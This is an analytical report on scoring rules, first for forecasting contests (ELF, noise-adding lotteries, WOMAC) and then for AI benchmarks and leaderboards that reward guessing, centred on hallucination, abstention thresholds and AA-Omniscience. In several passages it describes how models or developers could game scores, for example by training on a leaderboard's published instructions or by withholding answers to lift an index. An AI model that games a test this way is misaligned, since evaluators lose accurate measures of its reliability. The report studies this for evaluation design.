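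Their solution is a lottery they call ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning. After the event, the organizer works out everyone's score, using 1 minus the Brier score so that higher is better. Each forecaster's chance then becomes

1/n + (own score − average of the others' scores)/n.

*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) used the same comparison with the other forecasters' average to set payments. Here the comparison sets each forecaster's chance of winning the prize, and these chances always add up to 1.

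An example from Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, shows why this helps. An event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the top score wins, Alice has no chance, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Under ELF, their chances are:

| Forecaster | If the event happens | If it does not | Overall |
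|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (0.5) | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Bob (0.9) | 51% | 11% | 31% |
| Charlie (0.1) | 11% | 51% | 31% |

If Alice reported 1 instead, she would raise her chance of winning from zero to 50% in the ordinary contest, but lower it from 39% to 30% under ELF. She can't affect the others' scores, so under ELF she can change her chance of winning only through her own proper score, and honesty is her best strategy. Dividing each forecaster's score by the total of all the scores would also give chances that add up to 1, but the rule would then be improper because the total depends on the outcome, as the divisor did in the daily skill scores for weather forecasts.

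A single lottery often picks the wrong person, since even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning against n − 1 others. With many questions, the organizer can hold a lottery for each one, award a point to its winner, and give the prize to whoever has the most points. Honesty is still strictly best for a forecaster who thinks the questions are independent. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. The organizer can also rank everyone by points. But the method needs a score with a worst possible value, so it can't use the logarithmic score.

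It needs very many questions. With 100 entrants, a perfect forecaster wins only about 2% of the points, and a poor one can easily do as well over a short contest. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of questions has to grow slightly faster than the number of entrants.

They propose instead that the organizer add random noise to each entrant's total score and give the prize to the entrant with the highest result. Suppose an entrant believes an event has a probability of 0.70 but reports 0.71. This improves the total by 0.0059 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.0141 if it doesn't. Without noise, either difference would decide a tied contest. With enough noise, each changes the chance of winning by an amount roughly proportional to its size. The loss then outweighs the gain on average, because the underlying score is proper.

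This makes contestants only approximately honest. A small exaggeration might still help, and some contestants may waste time looking for one. But a report that differs from a contestant's belief by more than a certain limit is a bad choice whatever the others do, and the organizer can set that limit by choosing the amount of noise.

Frongillo and colleagues give formulas for how many questions are enough. For their own method, the formula applies to a closely related lottery in which an entrant's chance rises exponentially with the total score. The figures below are for a 95% chance of choosing a winner whose average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best entrant's:

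| Entrants | Top score wins, if everyone is honest | ELF | Exponential lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 440,000 | 170,000 |
| 3,485 | 2,200 | 22 million | 240,000 |

These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, and a real contest might need far fewer. But the target is very loose. All 300 entrants in Aldous's first simulation would have met it, since the worst had an average squared error of 0.09. Reducing the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies every figure by 100. Kaggle's contest scored 63 games, and even AI tests with thousands of questions are well short of the lottery figures.

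### Scoring entrants against one another

*WOMAC*, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd" (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is meant to reduce the luck in the scores instead of adding more. Suppose an event has a 5% chance and happens anyway. A forecaster who reported 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88, even though she was almost exactly right. WOMAC compares her report with an estimate of the true probability. If the estimate is 4%, her penalty is only 0.0004.

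The organizer makes that estimate without using the forecaster's own reports or the outcome of the question being scored. The organizer uses the outcomes of the other questions to identify her most accurate rivals, perhaps the top 5%, and averages their forecasts on this question. Her penalty is the squared distance between her report and that average. The organizer repeats this for every entrant and question, and the entrant with the lowest total penalty wins. The same reports and outcomes always produce the same winner because the method uses no lottery.

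Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past contests, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly scored forecasters on a random set of questions and checked how well those scores predicted the forecasters' Brier scores on ten other questions. In both contests, WOMAC scores were better predictors than ordinary Brier scores. But the forecasters had competed under ordinary scoring, so the tests don't show how people would behave under WOMAC.

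The case for honesty under WOMAC is also incomplete. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the organizer scores everyone against the true probabilities and the forecasters' information and errors follow certain common patterns. This guarantee is weaker than ELF's because it assumes the other entrants are honest too. The proof also doesn't cover WOMAC itself, which has only an estimate of the true probabilities.

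Contestants might try to predict what the best forecasters will say instead of reporting their own beliefs. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that outcomes determine who counts as best, so the best forecasters' average should be close to the truth. That is reasonable when good forecasters have similar information, but it can penalize a forecaster who knows more than the others. If she has good reason to believe 90% and the best of the others average 40%, her honest report gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. She would score better by reporting 40%.

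| Method | Honesty | Questions needed | Same winner every time? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score wins | Approximate between two close, uncertain rivals, but not in general | Few, if everyone is honest | Yes | Standard |
| ELF | Strictly best if questions seem independent | Grows slightly faster than the number of entrants | No | No known major contest |
| Noise-adding | Approximate, whatever others do | Grows with the logarithm of the number of entrants | No | No known major contest |
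| WOMAC | Proved only for scoring against the true probabilities | Fewer than ordinary scoring, in tests on past data | Yes | Tests on two past contests |

Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used ELF or the noise-adding method. They think the randomness is an important reason. An organizer would have to tell the entrant with the best score that someone else had won by chance, and a company that recruits through contests would have to accept a winner who may not be the best candidate.

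Organizers can weaken the incentive to misreport without using a lottery. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less on the leaderboard during a contest, since contestants distort their forecasts most when they know they are far ahead or far behind. MacKay advises dropping the winner-takes-all prize.

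## Accuracy-only leaderboards and the proposal to state the penalty

On an accuracy-only leaderboard, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a language model risks nothing by guessing, whereas an entrant who gambles on a game in Kaggle's basketball contest risks a worse score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang have worked at OpenAI, and their co-author Santosh Vempala is at Georgia Tech. They released the argument as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published the revised version in April 2026.

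Their opening example is the question "What does PGGB stand for?" In November 2025, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for more context. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

Scoring on accuracy alone rewards any guess that has some chance of being right. Better models would have less need to guess, but some questions will stay unanswerable, such as when a person was born if they have never made their birthday public.

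Kalai and colleagues also explain how the false answers arise in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A researcher can use the same model to sort true statements from false ones by checking whether it gives each statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task, less some terms that are usually small. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a pretrained model will make up some birthdays even if its training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain instead, but judging the result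 by accuracy gives developers a reason not to train it that way.

### What the popular benchmarks reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four well-known leaderboards. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own benchmark.

Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for "I don't know". MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without that option. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix faults in real software, and a model that reports uncertainty gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix. The published results for Humanity's Last Exam also include each model's calibration error, but the main measure is accuracy.

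The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply gets 3 or 4 if it doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 if it is "fair" but contains some factual errors or hallucinations. A model that admits it doesn't know could therefore score lower than one that makes up part of its answer.

The survey is small and covers benchmarks chosen for their influence, so it doesn't show how all AI tests treat abstention. HELM's much larger collection includes some tests in which "I don't know" is the right answer. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. But HELM leaves that test out of the leaderboard it features first. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

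### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 factual questions with short answers. Its grading separates right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but developers often report only accuracy, which is not what its creators intended. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on it twice, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
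|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

An accuracy leaderboard using the first run would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If the leaderboard subtracted one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. A model that never answered would score zero and beat them both.

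When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead on accuracy too. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100 than in the first run, but got only about 6 more right. Abstaining had therefore been sensible, since it was right on 43% of the questions it answered in the first run and only about 9% of the rest when it had to guess. The first run's accuracy figures reflected both each model's knowledge and how readily it guessed.

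### Writing the scoring into the question

The traditional remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as many human exams do. In 2026, Anthropic used a version of this, a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. But no single threshold suits every question, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than misstating an elevator's capacity. The harm from the same mistake can also depend on how the answer is used. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, give the example of a wrong birthday, which matters little in casual use but a great deal if a hospital uses it to confirm a patient's treatment.

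Operators have also usually applied penalties only when adding up the scores, so the model can't take them into account. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, the operator might tell the model in the question to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. The operator then doesn't have to decide how harmful each mistake would be in real life. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding these instructions to the benchmarks that leaderboards already use.

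To test the effect on incentives, they took a simple method of reducing errors and checked whether it would improve a model's score. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. In February 2026, they tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each cell below gives the average score without the method, then with it:

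| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

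The method lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy but raised every score when the scoring was stated, at the penalties in the table and at penalties of 3 and 9. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

Unlike the other gains, the gains of 0.01 or 0.02 in the "told to guess" column come from a second attempt at the question, not from admitting ignorance. A model that must always guess can't use a method that abstains, so Kalai and colleagues had it choose the better of its two answers.

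The penalty also matters more to the incentive than the decision to state it. With a penalty of 1 that the models knew nothing about, the method already improved all four scores. The first two columns imply that it cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Any penalty above about half a point would make that worthwhile, and the other three models need even less. (Horokh and Rizzo write that the method lowers the net score when the scoring is not stated, but the published figures show that it lowers only accuracy.)

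Stating the scoring does help in other ways. Models can guess less when the penalty for mistakes is higher. Even without the method, stating the penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the scoring also makes accuracy a fairer way to compare knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 by 12 points in accuracy when the questions didn't mention scoring, but by only 4 points when both models had to guess.

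A developer who always keeps the higher-scoring version would therefore reject the method under ordinary accuracy and adopt it under open rubrics. The experiment doesn't test whether real developers would do this. Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model against open rubrics, or run a public leaderboard with them to see what developers would submit. Their method also makes three requests to a model instead of the usual one. The extra requests alone might lead a developer to reject it, and the scores weren't adjusted for them.

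### What a stated penalty leaves out

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without stated scoring are closer to real use. An open rubric can test whether a model adjusts to stated stakes, but not whether it can infer that a question about an elevator's capacity calls for more care than one about an acronym.

Stating the penalty also gives models no incentive to abstain when the penalty isn't stated. Suppose two models behave identically on questions that state the penalty, but when they are unsure on other questions, one guesses and the other abstains. An open-rubric leaderboard would give them the same score. The cautious model would no longer lose points for abstaining, as GPT-5-mini did, but it wouldn't gain any either. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a test could leave the scoring unstated and use penalties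 suited to each question's context. But then somebody has to decide how bad each mistake is, which open rubrics were meant to avoid.

Grading every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also ignores partial doubt. "It was probably 1912" gets the same grade as "It was 1912", although the first usefully warns the reader that the date may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues chose the three grades for simplicity and would like tests to consider phrases such as "I would guess".

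### Whether confidence affects abstention

An open rubric works as intended only if a model estimates its chance of being right and compares that estimate with the stated threshold. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 could come from a failure at either step. Kalai and colleagues describe them as overconfidence, but a model that estimated its chances well but ignored the threshold could also score below zero.

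There is good evidence that a model's confidence influences whether it abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. They first had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer every question, and it got 63.7% right. They measured its confidence in each answer by the probability it gave that option, adjusted to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions.

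They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the model to be very careful. It abstained on 56.6% of them. When its confidence in the first round was 10 percentage points higher, its chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty or topic.

This correlation could have another cause, so Kumaran and colleagues also changed the confidence directly. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model whose internal activity researchers can alter. They measured how that activity differed between questions the model answered with high and low confidence, then added or subtracted the difference as it responded to 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without this change, 66.5% when they lowered its confidence as far as they tried, and 7.0% when they raised it. They attribute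 about two thirds of the effect to the change in confidence, and about a quarter to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still decide poorly. When GPT-4o could abstain, its wrong answers fell from 36.3% of the questions to 13.4%, but its right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, its average score would have dropped from 0.27 to 0.17, while with a penalty of 3 it would have risen from −0.45 to −0.10. The instructions didn't mention a penalty, so the model couldn't tell how cautious to be.

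In the last part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues did state a threshold, and varied it from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but was much too cautious. At a threshold of 46%, it abstained about half the time even when its confidence was 80%.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Gemma rarely abstained under the instructions written for GPT-4o, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They left a Llama model out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when it had the option. The results show that models can adjust how often they abstain based on a threshold when the wording is suitable, but a leaderboard's wording might not have this effect.

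### Whether models obey the stated threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the exact wording that Kalai and colleagues used. In the main test, four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), each at three stages of training, answered 1,000 short factual questions under several thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored below a model that always abstained.

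On half of the questions, Moon also varied the instructions. The average share of abstentions at a threshold of 75% depended heavily on the wording:

| Instructions | Abstained |
|---|---|
| The original rule | 20% |
| The original rule, plus a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |
| The rule written as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| The original rule, plus a request for a short reply | 9% |
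| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |

Raising the threshold did little to increase abstention. Going from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it, although a model following the rule should have abstained at least as often. With the line, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, which left little room for an increase. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

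Moon then looked at individual questions. A model with a fixed level of confidence should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Under the original rule, the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Stating a threshold might change a model's confidence, so Moon doesn't count all of these as failures to follow the rule.

In a further test, Moon showed each version one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was correct (say, 80%), and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, it should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if the threshold is 90%. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. This result is harder to interpret because some of the models partly relied on their own estimate instead of the one Moon supplied.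 A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but with the "I abstain" line, it still abstained on its own answers only 3.4 points more often.

These results may not apply to the strongest models. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. Moon also cites work by Wu and colleagues in which leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, though not by the amount that would have maximized their scores. The models did better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. But in RiskEval, which Moon also cites, abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. Newer models may follow thresholds better, but a leaderboard operator would need to check, since a rise in abstention after adding a rubric could come just from the rubric's mention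 of abstaining.

Moon also tried deciding for the model when to abstain. The model always gave its best guess and then judged whether that guess was correct. Moon converted this judgment into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld the guess if the probability was below the threshold. This approach answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It scored clearly better than the "I abstain" instructions at 50%, but not at 75%. It also depended on fitting the conversion to similar questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set that included more obscure subjects, the score at 75% fell below that of always abstaining.

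Training a model to follow thresholds had mixed results. Moon first trained OLMo 3, one of the small models, on thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, responding to 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, that version went back to answering 93% of the time.

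Moon trained the second version only once, and a larger model might learn a more general rule. Still, the result suggests that a developer could do well on an open-rubric leaderboard by training a model on the leaderboard's exact wording, without making it more careful in ordinary use. The model might go back to guessing as soon as the wording changed. An operator could make this harder by varying the instructions from question to question and keeping some versions secret.

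## A leaderboard that penalizes wrong answers

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, launched AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard that deducts points for wrong answers. Its reason was much the same as the one Kalai and colleagues had given. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), applies the argument against rewarding guesses only to factual questions, because an attempt at writing new code can be useful even if it might not work.

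*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tried them on models from many labs, and dropped or revised questions that were too easy or ambiguous. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have to answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

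The instructions are to give only the answer, but to be clear about not knowing or needing more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". They don't specify how much better, so the test isn't an open rubric. A model could reasonably read this as an instruction to answer only when it is 90% sure.

Another language model then grades the replies. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits to being uncertain counts as not attempted. So does a reply that says it doesn't know and then names two likely candidates, which means that a model can mention a guess without penalty if it clearly disowns it. The score is

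net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Partial answers and abstentions count as zero, and the answering threshold is 50%.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right and scored below zero.

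A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest deducting only half a point for a wrong answer in a later version. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0. The change would also encourage more guessing, because it would lower the answering threshold to one third.

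The score may not have been at fault, though. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, most of these models were worse than no answers at all on these questions. But the system had picked the questions partly because models found them hard, so the result doesn't mean that the models were usually wrong in ordinary use.

### From 5 points to 67

The leading scores rose quickly. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model didn't get fully right. For some of the models below, the last two columns are approximate because they come from subtracting the net score from the accuracy.

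| Results from | Model | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus (1st) | 5 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (1st) | 33 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (1st) | 43 | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (2nd) | 43 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (1st) | 67 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

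The September leader, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* put one point ahead of Fable 5.1, was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the improvement on the original questions came from knowing more. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, accuracy rose by 31 points and wrong answers fell by about 7. When Fable 5 set a record in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise credited its accuracy and not a low hallucination rate. (That record belongs to a pair of models, since the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of the questions.)

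The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Fable 5.2's is about 57%, but only about 13% of its answers are wrong. The rate can also rise without the model making more mistakes. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 it had abstained on, its rate rises to 83%, because the same 25 mistakes are now divided by the 30 questions it didn't get right, instead of 50.

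The questions changed in October, so the jump to 67 doesn't measure how much the models improved after September. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published for developers, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* notes that most models score lower on the new set. That suggests Fable 5.2 improved even more than the two scores imply, but the corrections could have raised the strongest models' scores, because a model loses points when its answer is right and the answer key is wrong.

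### The same answers in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number and ranks models by it. It has included AA-Omniscience since version 4.0, in January 2026. But the Index doesn't use the net score. It uses accuracy, A, and one minus the hallucination rate, H, as separate parts with their own weights:

| Index version | In use from | Weight of accuracy | Weight of 1 − H |
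|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% (reportedly) | 6.25% (reportedly) |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 to 5.0.1 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |

This changes when a model should answer. H has a fault like the one Murphy found in daily skill scores for weather forecasts, because its denominator isn't fixed. In H, the model's own answers change the denominator. Each right answer removes a question from the group used to calculate H, so the wrong answers already in that group make up a larger share.

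The firm doesn't publish an answering threshold for the Index, so the one below is this report's own calculation. Suppose a model has answered a large number N of questions and must either answer one more or abstain. Under the version 5 weights, its score is proportional to 2A + (1 − H), and the number of questions it hasn't got right is N(1 − A).

If it answers correctly instead of abstaining, A rises by 1/N, which adds 2/N to the score. But H also rises, by about H/[N(1 − A)], because the same wrong answers are now divided by a smaller number. If it answers wrongly, A stays the same and H rises by 1/[N(1 − A)]. Multiplying everything by N(1 − A) leaves a gain of 2(1 − A) − H for a right answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one. With a probability p of being right, answering is better when

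p × [2(1 − A) − H] > 1 − p,

which means that p has to be above

1 / [2(1 − A) + (1 − H)].

With equal weights, the 2 becomes a 1. The threshold applies to one more question, with the model's other answers held fixed.

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Threshold, equal weights | Threshold, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 60% | 50% | none | 0.77 |
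| 79% | 57% | none | none |

If two models are each 65% sure of an answer and their developers care about the Index, the one with 30% accuracy should answer and the one with 60% accuracy should abstain. Under the net score, both should answer.

"None" means that the formula gives a number above 1, so even an answer that is certain to be right lowers the score. The last row has roughly Fable 5.2's figures. Counting out of 100 questions, and treating partial answers as abstentions, shows what happens to such a model:

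| Change | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Points towards the Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 |
| It learns one answer it had abstained on | 80 | 12 | 8 | 68 | 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00 |
| It learns all nine | 88 | 12 | 0 | 76 | 8.80 + 0 = 8.80 |
| It withholds 20 answers, half of them right | 69 | 2 | 29 | 67 | 6.90 + 4.68 = 11.58 |

The loss from a single right answer is tiny, and developers are unlikely to hide right answers to avoid it. The other two rows matter more. A model that learns nine new facts and makes no new mistakes loses 1.2 points on the Index. One that withholds 20 answers, each with a 50% chance of being right, gains 1.5 points, although its net score stays the same. The Index still always rewards learning that turns a wrong answer into a right one.

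The Index and the net score can also rank two models differently. On version 1.1, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have hallucination rates of 4%. A model with that rate would need an accuracy of only about 52% to earn as many Index points from this test as Fable 5.2. Its net score would be about 51, compared with Fable 5.2's 67.

Equal weights favored abstaining even more. A program that always abstains has an accuracy of zero and a hallucination rate of zero, so it would have received no marks for accuracy and full marks for avoiding hallucination. A model could beat it only if its accuracy was higher than its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed figures for more than 200 models and settings in March 2026, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview met that condition. In June, the firm reduced the advantage of abstaining by doubling the weight of accuracy relative to hallucination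 rate. A model that answers everything now matches the abstaining program if it gets half the questions right, as it does under the net score.

Putting the net score into the Index would keep the threshold at 50% for every model, because that score is divided by the total number of questions. The firm may prefer two parts because they are easier to explain, and accuracy and hallucination do describe different things, but adding them together shifts the threshold.

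AA-Omniscience is also only 15% of the Index. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, 1,000 questions, half of them testing knowledge, refined from Humanity's Last Exam. Models are instructed to state their confidence in each answer, but the Index counts only whether the answer is right, so a guess still can't lower the score.

### Whether the leaderboard changed the models

If developers responded to the leaderboard, later models should abstain more often when they don't know the answer. The March 2026 figures are useful for checking this because they cover several generations of models on the original questions. The words in parentheses are settings for how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and the net scores are calculated from the other two columns.

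| Developer | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 82% | −8 |
| | GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 51% | 6 |
| | GPT-5.2 (extra high) | 44% | 80% | −1 |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex (extra high) | 52% | 87% | 10 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 87% | −14 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | 56% | 91% | 16 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 33 |
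| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 46% | 60% | 13 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum) | 46% | 61% | 14 |
| Z AI | GLM-4.7 | 29% | 90% | −35 |
| | GLM-5 | 27% | 34% | 2 |

The best evidence for an effect comes from Google and the Chinese developer Z AI. Out of every 100 questions, GLM-4.7 got 29 right and 64 wrong, while GLM-5 got 27 right and 25 wrong. GLM-5 scored 37 points higher, despite slightly lower accuracy, because it answered far fewer questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had almost the same accuracy as its predecessor and about half as many wrong answers. The Grok models may have moved in the same direction. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% in March, and in April Artificial Analysis listed a version of Grok 4.20 at 17%, the lowest of any model.

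Developers had a reason to lower their models' hallucination rates. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the Gemini model led Claude Opus 4.6 by four points on the overall Index. Hallucination rate has a weight of 6.25% in the Index, so Gemini's 41-point drop was worth about 2.6 of those four points.

OpenAI's models fit this explanation badly. The hallucination rate fell by 31 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but OpenAI released GPT-5.1 the week before the leaderboard appeared, so the drop can't have been a response to the published results. The rate rose again after the leaderboard launched. Anthropic's rate hardly changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Later, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the leaderboard, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%, because it answered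 more often when uncertain.

That last result is consistent with the scoring rule. A 50% threshold allows a good deal of guessing, and a model that gains more right answers than wrong ones will climb the leaderboard. A developer can raise the net score by improving the model's knowledge or by having it abstain more often when it is likely to be wrong, and most of the leaders have relied on better knowledge.

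The drops could have several other causes. Developers may have been trying to reduce hallucinations anyway, because customers dislike them. GPT-5.1 is fairly good evidence that at least one developer had succeeded before the leaderboard existed. Any change in Anthropic's models could also be a response to the company's own tests that use a net score.

Some of the changes may come from the reasoning settings rather than the models. GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 90% without reasoning and 51% at the high setting. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61% at the medium setting and 80% at the extra-high one. So part of the apparent reversal between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 may come from comparing a high setting with an extra-high one.

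Models may also have become better at following this particular instruction. Moon's experiments suggest that a model that has learned to abstain under one wording might still guess when a user asks the same question without that instruction. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private, and in version 4.2 of the Index it gave more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But Jackson and colleagues published the instructions in full, so a developer could train a model on them without seeing any of the private questions.

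Artificial Analysis compared scores on public and private questions at the launch of version 1.1 and found that the net scores of 86 models differed by 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence that the public questions are representative. The comparison can't rule out later training on the public questions, because the firm had only just released the new set. It also wouldn't detect training on the instructions, which are the same for both sets.

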